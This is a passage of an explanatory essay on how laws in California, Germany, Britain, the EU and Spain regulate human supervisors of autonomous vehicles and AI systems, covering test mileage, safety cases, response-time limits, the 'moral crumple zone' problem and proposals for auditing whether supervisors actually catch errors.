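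California requires autonomous vehicle companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before they apply to offer a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each test phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The DMV adopted the rules on 28 April 2026, and they take effect in stages.

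By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash would only show that a car's crash rate is below 60 per million miles, which is about 15 times the human rate in the IIHS study. Waymo's fleet drives 50,000 miles in roughly two hours. Meeting the requirement therefore can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver, though the testing can reveal a car that is obviously unfit for the road.

Most of the proof must therefore come from the "safety case", a document in which the company argues from evidence that its vehicles are safe. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, the safety case must cover at least 14 areas, and the DMV may hire outside experts to evaluate it. The DMV must find that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk", but the rules don't define the term. A company needs a modified permit, more test miles and a revised safety case for any of seven kinds of change,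 including a different level of automation and different days of operation. This partly addresses the problem of updates and new places.

The DMV can also move a company back a stage. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, but now it can limit the number of cars, the hours, the weather or the types of road, or require a person in the car. It used this power in November to bar Waymo from freeways.

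The new reports may be the most useful part for judging supervision. Companies must now report their mileage, system failures and every "immobilisation", in which a stuck car needs retrieving or a person to drive it. For each immobilisation, they must report how many minutes the car stood still, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or railway tracks, and whether other cars of the same company were stuck at the same time. Previously, the DMV had heard about such cases only from the news and social media, according to the Assembly committee. Companies no longer have to count "disengagements", in which a test driver takes over or the system gives up. Zhao and colleagues had argued that a falling trend in these is not a sound basis for safety claims.

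### What the law demands of the supervisor

Laws differ in whether they require a person to be present, to have certain powers, or to respond within a certain time:

| Law | What the supervisor must be able to do | Time limit in figures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's autonomous vehicle rules | Stop the car and follow emergency officials' instructions | 30 seconds to answer them; two minutes to order cars out of an emergency zone | Adopted April 2026, taking effect in stages |
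| Germany's Autonomous Driving Act | Approve a manoeuvre or switch the driving system off | None | In force since 2021 |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Varies with the operator's licence | Left to later regulations | Passed in 2024; full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, override and stop a high-risk system | None | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
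| EU rules on financial services sold at a distance | Take over from a chatbot if the customer asks | None | Apply since June 2026 |
| Spain's customer service law | Speak to customers who ask for a person | Three minutes for 95% of calls | Passed December 2025, with a year to adapt |

Since July 2026, California has required a remote worker who knows the vehicle's situation to answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds. The 53-minute hold would clearly have violated this rule. But the DMV's summary mentions no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer, or on how many cars one person may assist.

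Remote assistants in California need training, certification and a driving licence, which the DMV has confirmed can be foreign. Remote drivers need three years' experience and a clean record. Remote drivers of heavy lorries may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. The Assembly committee notes that other remote drivers have no such limit, although taxi drivers do. The California Teamsters, a union, have vowed to challenge the rules.

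Germany's law requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", who doesn't have to watch it continuously. If the vehicle can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge the proposal. It must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people. Waymo's remote assistance works similarly and has the same weakness, since a vehicle can refuse a dangerous manoeuvre only when it detects the danger.

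Under Britain's Act, a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore can't get approval for a car that depends on somebody in an office to spot a cyclist. The safety standard for approval refers to careful and competent human drivers, a stricter benchmark than the average driver in Waymo's comparison.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems in areas such as recruitment and credit. Cars come under separate vehicle rules such as Regulation 157. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it. The organisation using the system must give them training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most sensitive uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated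 products. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes, without offering evidence, that such oversight works, and leaves standards bodies to define it.

Spain's three-minute limit is far easier to check. The call centre in the earlier example, with 12 staff and a load of ten, would answer about 83% of escalated calls within three minutes, which breaks the rule. With 14 staff it would answer 98% in time. The law regulates waiting times as well as the right to speak to a person, so a firm whose AI agent starts escalating more calls would have to hire more staff or break the rule.

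### A person to take the blame

Requiring a human supervisor can also do harm if the person's main function is to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, but Uber's decisions about braking and staffing had removed other safeguards.

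The objection is stronger when the supervisor could not have done better. Manheim and Homewood describe people whose job is to approve decisions a computer has already made, which gives an automated process only "a veneer of human oversight". If such a person has four seconds per case and a manager who complains about delays, a law requiring their approval protects the company more than the public.

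Lawmakers can set requirements for supervisors' response time, authority and workload, and make companies test whether they meet them. A rule could require supervisors to respond within a set time in 95% of cases, including during a simulated blackout, and cap the number of cases each supervisor handles per hour. It could also allow supervisors to stop the system without a manager's permission and forbid the company to penalise them for stopping it unnecessarily. Inspectors could check response times and caseloads from logs, and the protections for supervisors from interviews and personnel records.

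Companies can also test whether supervisors notice errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, where most testers approved a dangerous command. By the rule of three, a company that wants to show that its supervisors miss fewer than 1% of dangerous cases would have to plant about 300 such cases and have the supervisors catch every one. Few teams would pass, and a company whose team failed would have to accept a higher miss rate and show that the system makes correspondingly fewer errors.

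Manheim and Homewood want companies to document which risk each kind of supervision addresses, what it depends on, how it can fail and when somebody will review it. This would expose arrangements that have stopped working. Their example is a self-driving car that relies on a passenger to take over when rain blinds its sensors. If the car starts carrying children on their own, that safeguard no longer exists, even though neither the car nor the rule has changed.

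Tests can show whether a supervisor had a realistic chance to prevent the harm, but legal rules are still needed to determine who is responsible for it. Under Britain's Act, the person in the driver's seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. In California, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can send a notice to the manufacturer instead of blaming a remote assistant. The Assembly committee points out that the notice carries no specified penalty, whereas a human driver would get a fine and could eventually lose their licence.
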